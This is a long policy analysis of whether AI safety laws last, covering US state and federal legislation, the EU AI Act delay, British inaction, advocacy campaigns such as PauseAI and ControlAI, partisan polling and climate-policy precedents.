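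An early court ruling went against the industry. Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September the judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling therefore doesn't settle xAI's main argument, that the law violates free speech. xAI has appealed.

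State laws also have organised defenders. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move to preempt them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass, because the war with Iran, government funding and the election left Congress little time. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the framework would still have let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and govern their own use of AI.

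In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years. In return, large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year and repeat the audit every six months. Violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day.

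That narrow preemption clause targeted the laws most relevant to severe AI risks. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it would have affected SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill most, and that a state could more easily have kept a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public. The clause would have expired after three years, but by then a state could have lost the staff and experience needed to enforce its law.

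Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties." Studies of how long laws survive give this mixed support. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were harder to repeal, but Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress amended them sooner. The draft would have addressed one common cause of decline, outdated definitions, by requiring officials to recommend each year from 2028 whether to update them. This would help if the 10²⁶ threshold became outdated.

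Groups with very different aims disliked the draft. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, joked that it was a true compromise because "everyone hates it". LawAI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

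The sponsors made some of those changes. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill sets duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser is the US policy director of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption and its auditing rules. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

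In just over a year, supporters of preemption went from asking for ten years of it with nothing in return to offering audits in exchange for a much narrower limit on the states. State laws gave safety advocates something to trade. Food companies had likewise accepted a national labelling requirement partly to get rid of Vermont's.

### What the new Congress has announced

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January. According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, they plan bills to protect consumers from data centres' electricity costs, require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Trahan will sponsor the testing and liability bills. Electricity costs are the part of AI policy that voters care about most. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic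 leader, listed them among his priorities at an event two days after the election.

AI safety became an issue in the contest for Senate leader. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, for a "day-one plan" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a strong system of outside evaluation and a select committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control.

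Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, reports that Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, developer liability and a joint House-Senate committee. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which would mainly require Congress to fund it again. Schumer's spokesperson promised that AI would be "a top priority" and said comprehensive legislation was in preparation.

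Schumer kept his position. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) puts his party's seats at 56 and doesn't mention AI, though it mainly lists appointments. The letters are better evidence of how much weight senators give AI. At least two Democratic senators treated it as a test of who should lead them, two months after 1% of adults named technology as the country's main problem.

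Schumer has led work on AI before without producing a comprehensive law. In 2023 he held a series of private forums for senators with technology executives, researchers and advocates, and in 2024 he and three colleagues published a list of priorities. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes the private format as a consequential mistake and calls for public hearings this time. Private meetings can make it easier for senators to admit what they don't know, but they also favour the organisations that can get invited, the advantage Culpepper found in quiet politics.

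Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint AI committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Such a committee could keep experienced staff on the subject for years. But the atomic energy committee controlled nuclear bills and secret information so tightly that other legislators struggled to challenge it. An AI committee would be less likely to become so hard to challenge if other committees kept their own powers over the industry. House members from both parties are also forming an AI safety caucus, which would have no power over bills but could coordinate its members.

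Trump opposes mandatory AI rules, so a new law would be hard to pass. Even if all 56 Democratic senators support a bill, they need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. Democrats could put testing rules into a bill that Trump wants to sign, such as the defence bill. A serious accident might also change how some Republicans vote. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was more likely than people expected.

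Congress does not need the president's signature to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks Democrats' plans for inquiries into AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Hearings could make voters aware of the companies' safety practices, as Carl Levin's hearings made them aware of Goldman Sachs's conduct.

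### Europe and Britain

The EU AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which apply to fairly few developers, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Duties for high-risk uses, which affect many employers, banks, schools and public agencies, were originally due to begin in August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Businesses had lobbied for a delay, and several governments worried that the Act would make Europe less competitive. Parliament and the governments postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. They settled the change in less than a year, while loosening the rules on gene-edited plants had taken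 almost three years. With the AI duties they faced a fixed deadline, and the public showed no sign of revolting against the delay.

The delay postpones the duties without removing them, and rules that companies cannot follow might have discredited the Act. But like Colorado's delay, it gives opponents time to ask for more, in this case until the end of 2027. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

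In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. It has still not introduced a bill, and press reports in 2025 linked the delay to a wish to stay close to the Trump administration. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But few people voted on the issue, and the government has suffered little visible political damage for not acting.

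The UK AI Security Institute, which the government created in 2023 to test advanced models, has survived a change of government and name. It has staff and money but no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it depends on companies' cooperation, much as the system in Trump's June order does.

### Which rules survived

The clearest difference between the rules that lasted and those that did not is how widely they apply. Five sets of binding duties in this record became law. The three that apply to a limited group of model developers, in California, New York and the EU, have not changed substantially since. Of the two that cover a wide range of AI users, Colorado's was replaced and the EU's was delayed. If breadth made no difference and any three of the five were equally likely to survive, the survivors would be the three narrow ones one time in ten. That is weak evidence, and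 it is weaker still because two of the five sets belong to the same EU law.

This pattern does not fit Wilson's theory well, which implies that a few companies facing high costs should resist a law more effectively than many companies facing low costs. The likely reason is that the narrow laws cost the large developers little. Several had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. Colorado's law would have created new work for organisations that had never had to assess an AI system, and many of them were well connected to local legislators.

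The laws that survived also tended to be ones that industry accepted. Newsom vetoed the bill that most large developers opposed and signed the one they could accept, and Hochul removed the provisions that would have burdened them most. But industry may accept a law simply because it is weak. SB 53 has lasted partly because Wiener first gave up audits and the shutdown requirement, so its survival is not evidence that a strict testing law would last.

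Statutes were harder to reverse quickly than executive orders. Trump needed one signature to end Biden's reporting requirement, while opponents of Colorado's AI law needed two years and two votes of the legislature. Trump's own orders are still in force, but that is weak evidence that orders last, because he is still in office. His successor could revoke them just as easily in January 2029.

There is too little evidence to judge the effect of funded enforcement. New York's office has not yet begun to apply the RAISE Act, and California relies on an attorney general with many other duties. The American and British AI institutes suggest that a funded organisation can outlast the policy or government that created it, but neither enforces a law.

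Voter attention cannot explain why the outcomes differed, because it was low in nearly every case. A fair test of its effect would need some AI safety laws that voters followed closely, and there are hardly any.

The laws are also very new. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months. If its risk of being seriously weakened were 10% every two years, it would have about a 95% chance of getting through its first year. If the risk were 25%, the chance would still be 87%, so one good year is weak evidence about which risk is closer to the truth. Newsom, who signed SB 53, will be replaced by a new governor in January 2027.

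## Whether more public attention would make AI law last longer

Voters have paid so little attention to AI safety laws that no one can tell from the laws' record what more attention would do. Campaigners have had to choose their strategies without that evidence. PauseAI, a protest group that wants an international halt to developing more advanced general-purpose AI, is trying to build a mass movement. ControlAI, a British non-profit, began by persuading legislators. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI politics, thinks advocates should keep the most technical questions away from voters for as long as they can.

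### Campaigns for mass attention

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They think many politicians are in her position. A politician may accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but if her constituents never mention it, she has little reason to take on a growing industry. Even a politician who has taken a stand may give way under pressure from lobbyists. Da Rui and Fournes want a movement that makes good policy possible and "durable after it passes".

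So far the movement is small. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and its largest march, in London in February, drew about 300 people. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months, and describes a possible march of a million people after an AI disaster. Without a disaster, attendance would take about seven years to grow from 300 to a million at that rate. A commenter on the post doubted the rate because about half of the 300 had come with another group, Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms.

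PauseAI says a disaster could bring in supporters very quickly, but only if an organisation is ready to recruit them. This fits Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters tend to change policy when organised groups are ready to use them.

Other campaigners start from grievances that people already have. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls. According to Gage, the campaign groups Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

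Some evidence suggests that messages about everyday grievances work better than messages about extreme risks. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the paper reporting these results, therefore advises against talking to the public directly about the most severe risks. But a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots will not necessarily defend a law on testing the most capable models, and a voter who is angry about data centres may support a candidate who would repeal that law.

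### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI asks British politicians to sign a statement that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would threaten national and global security. The statement also mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to politicians in person and 14 to their staff. More than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026, although aides and members of Parliament had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She noticed little difference between the parties.

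The campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI. They included 93 members of the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 7% of MPs had signed. About three staff did most of the parliamentary work. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed, although those who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who don't.

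The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government decides which bills get parliamentary time, and it has still not introduced its own. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

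Support from legislators can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, which organises Conservative politicians who favour environmental policies, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024. ControlAI is less vulnerable because its supporters come from several parties, but it would still have to brief many of their successors.

Pressure from politicians may still be enough to enforce some promises. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians, complaining that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. It gave the institute early access to its next major model a couple of months later. The letter may not have caused the change, but a company that expects more such letters has a reason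 to keep its commitments.

ControlAI and PauseAI differ mainly over what to do first. ControlAI gives the public a tool for emailing politicians, and lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from its British subscribers produced 5 to 10 of the signatures. It also pays popular YouTube creators to make videos. One of these got 1.6 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together got just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

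### Leicht's case against raising salience

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once voters care about some aspect of AI, the politics of that issue will depend more on the economy and the news than on the merits of any policy. Voters worried about AI's effect on jobs, for example, might blame AI for unemployment that had other causes. A law passed in response could lose support when unemployment fell, whether or not the law was working.

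Politicians would also fit AI into arguments they were already having. Leicht cites Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who have taken up AI safety as part of their campaign against corporate power. He thinks their proposal, a moratorium on new data centres, is badly designed and has almost no chance of passing. He would prefer advocates to work out sound policies and give them to politicians before voters become interested.

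Leicht warned in an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that a movement would find it hard to change its demands. If campaigners had organised around a limit of 10²⁵ training operations, he argues, that demand would be unworkable today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could see from falling deaths that each step had worked, but AI safety has no such measure. A movement could also be taken over by people with other complaints about technology companies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, made a similar point in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, citing the argument over data centres' water use.

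Leicht also worries that politicians, who treat protesters as a sign of what other voters think, may ignore a protest if wealthy donors turn out to have organised it. He therefore prefers narrow groups with a clear membership, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

PauseAI has partly answered these objections by putting its main demand in its name, which makes it harder for newcomers to redirect the group. But the name also makes the demand harder to change, which was Leicht's first complaint.

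One objection to Leicht is that voters should have a say in decisions this important. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. He would give the representatives until about the next presidential election. The companies will be lobbying in the meantime, so his plan depends on safety groups remaining rich and well connected enough to oppose them. Much of those groups' election money has come from one developer, Anthropic.

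Leicht accepts that public attention is good at blocking proposals. The opponents of the federal moratorium on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to guests on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, and they could defeat it without agreeing on what should replace it. People who defend a law are usually trying to block something too, so his objections apply more strongly to a campaign to write an AI law than to a campaign against its repeal.

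### The two arguments in premises

The case that attention would make an AI law last longer has three premises:

1. Voters who care about the law can punish legislators who weaken it.
2. Legislators will expect this and leave the law alone.
3. Attention will give the law organised defenders.

Arnold's theory implies that the first premise holds best for a recorded vote on repeal. The third premise matters more for budget cuts and delays, because an organisation with a few paid staff can read a budget and tell its members what changed. PauseAI and similar groups would help most if they kept doing this after a law passed, when there is less reason to protest.

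Attention can also hurt a law if the people who notice it dislike it, as older Americans disliked the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. The first premise therefore depends on voters still wanting AI regulated once they start to care about it.

The case against attention has three premises of its own:

1. Attention turns AI into a conflict between the parties, so the law is in danger whenever power changes hands.
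2. Attention favours measures that voters can see over measures that work.
3. Attention fades after the law passes.

The campaigns of 2026 support the second premise. Anyone can see whether a town has allowed a data centre, but few people can judge a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities. Pressure from voters is therefore likely to produce more rules about data centres than about models, unless legislators connect the two.

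Freitas-Groff found that fading attention helped state policies last, so it is less of a problem than it sounds. It is more dangerous for the parts of a law that need new funding or decisions every year.

The most serious objection is that party conflict could reverse the effect of attention. A rough measure of the pressure Republican voters put on a Republican legislator might be the weight those voters give AI multiplied by the margin between those who want strict rules and those who don't. In *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% put innovation first, a margin of 55 points. If voters give AI a weight of 0.01, the pressure is 0.01 × 55 = 0.55 in favour of strict rules.

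If attention raised the weight to 0.05 and nobody changed sides, the pressure would be 2.75. If party conflict also cut the margin to 11 points, the pressure would be 0.55 again and the campaign would have gained nothing. If Republicans came to oppose strict rules by 15 points, the pressure on a Republican legislator would be −0.75, and voting to repeal the law would become politically rewarding. So more attention helps the law last only while large majorities in both parties want roughly the same thing.

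### Whether AI is already a party issue

Members of Congress have largely split by party on AI. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a database that classified 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's usual view.

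The database probably exaggerates the division over AI safety laws. It leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who have said little may have weaker views. Mathur, who calls her method subjective, counted support for faster building permits as a sign of a positive view. But a member can want data centres built quickly and still want companies to test their models. She also moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected, which lowered the critical share by about nine percentage points. Some Democrats evidently do not want a reputation for opposing AI.

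This division developed while hardly any voters named AI as a major problem, so low public attention to an issue does not keep the parties in agreement on it. In 2024 all 24 members of a bipartisan House group on AI endorsed the same 85 recommendations. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that President Trump's decision to leave the industry alone had set back cooperation in Congress.

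Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of it, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. This difference seems fairly recent. In the Axios Harris survey of company reputations, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart in 2026, as The Washington Times (2026) reported in May.

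They agree much more about what the government should do. Early in 2026, *New Polling* from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, found that 81% of voters in closely contested House districts wanted guardrails and 8% wanted no regulation. In September, Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community by 52% to 18%, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Even among Trump's strongest supporters, more opposed one than supported it.

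| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely voters who put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Voters who oppose a data centre in their community (CBS exit poll, November 2026) | 87% | 62% | 25 |
| Members of Congress classed as generally critical of AI (NOTUS, June 2026) | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | About 45 |

Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times and Siena poll published on 15 September gave Republicans 42% and Democrats 40%. That difference is within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were not behind. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

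Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. In early October they led by 32% to 23% in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), but 44% trusted neither party or weren't sure. On immigration, only 20% gave those answers. Many people probably have no settled view of which party is better on AI and answer differently depending on how hard the question pushes them to choose. Opinion is unlikely to have moved this much in three weeks.

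Such voters may follow their party's leaders once the leaders disagree loudly. Among Republicans in Navigator's polls, AI's net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) rose from −1 in September to +15 just after Trump's AI summit. But it had been +17 the previous December, so September may have been the exception.

### The climate precedent

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". In Gallup's 1997 poll, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

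Federal environmental policy became less stable as the parties moved apart. In 1990 the House voted 401 to 25 to strengthen the Clean Air Act, and those amendments are still in force. In 2009 a bill to limit greenhouse gases passed the House by only 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, and never reached a vote in the Senate. President Obama turned to regulation instead, but the Supreme Court suspended his limits on power plants in 2016 before they took effect, and the Trump administration repealed them in 2019. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. No Republican voted for the 2022 clean energy tax credits, and a Republican Congress cut many of them in 2025.

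Public attention doesn't explain the timing of the division. Most of it had appeared by January 2009, when global warming came last of 20 priorities in a Pew survey. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later examined news coverage and found that Democratic leaders' statements about climate change had been more prominent than Republicans'. They argue that Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to those statements. If they are right, who speaks for an issue can matter more than how many people are thinking about it.

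California's 2006 climate law did better when voters noticed it. In 2010, oil companies paid for a ballot measure that would have suspended the law until unemployment fell, and 62% of voters rejected the measure. Legislators have since extended the law's emissions trading system twice. But Democrats have controlled the legislature throughout, so the law's supporters never had to defend it against a hostile majority there.

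Friends of the Earth started a mass campaign for Britain's Climate Change Act in 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support, according to lgonza. The Act became law in November 2008, with only a handful of MPs voting against it. It survived 14 years of Conservative-led government, during which ministers made its target stricter. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, so it may have lasted more because the parties agreed on it than because of the original campaign.

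American voters' views on AI rules now look more like their views on climate in 1997 than in 2008. Campaigners who want an AI law to last therefore have good reason to recruit prominent Republicans as well as Democrats. Tomorrow Together aims to make Democrats the party that opposes the industry. This could help pass a law in 2027, but it would give the next Republican majority a reason to repeal it. Public First's attempt to support both parties is better suited to making a law last, even though most of its Republican candidates lost.

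### Protecting a law without mass attention

Some laws contain features that give a few people a continuing reason to defend them. One such feature is a duty to publish information, which can bring a law back into the news every year. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. James Hamilton found that when the government first published the figures, the companies named lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let many factories file shorter reports, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. Companies supply the numbers themselves, which is a weakness. Reports also create no pressure if people can't tell which company is responsible, and California plans to publish only anonymised summaries of the AI incidents that developers report.

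Fees can protect a regulator from some budget cuts. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992, and the fees now cover most of the cost of those reviews. But the programme expires every five years, and before Congress renews it, the agency negotiates with the industry over how fast the reviews will be. An AI agency that depended on developers' fees could come under similar pressure to test quickly.

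Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it. In 2018 electricity companies asked the government to keep its 2012 limits on mercury from power plants because they had already spent more than $18 billion to comply. The Trump administration withdrew the legal justification for the limits in 2020 but left the limits in place. But the companies did not support stricter rules. The government tightened the standards in 2024, and Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from the new version in 2025. AI developers might likewise defend the tests they already run and resist tests for new dangers.

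Auditors have a direct financial interest in compulsory audits. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required outside auditors to check companies' financial controls. Large companies must still pay for these checks, though Congress permanently exempted many smaller ones in 2010. An auditor chosen and paid by its client may be reluctant to report a serious fault. An insurer has a stronger reason to look for faults, since it pays for accidents, and American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s. But boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers have no comparable record of severe AI accidents and might refuse to cover them.

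Scheduled reviews can prevent a law from becoming outdated. The Clean Air Act requires the government to reconsider its main air quality standards every five years, and the government has tightened the ozone limit several times. Officials have often missed the deadline and acted only after environmental groups sued, so a review works best if outsiders can sue to enforce it. A scheduled review is also much safer than an expiry date. Congress set its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 although most Americans wanted to keep it.

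Developers will resist many of these features when legislators first propose them, so supporters may need public attention to get them into law, though that attention doesn't have to last. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud, and it required factories to report their chemicals less than two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.
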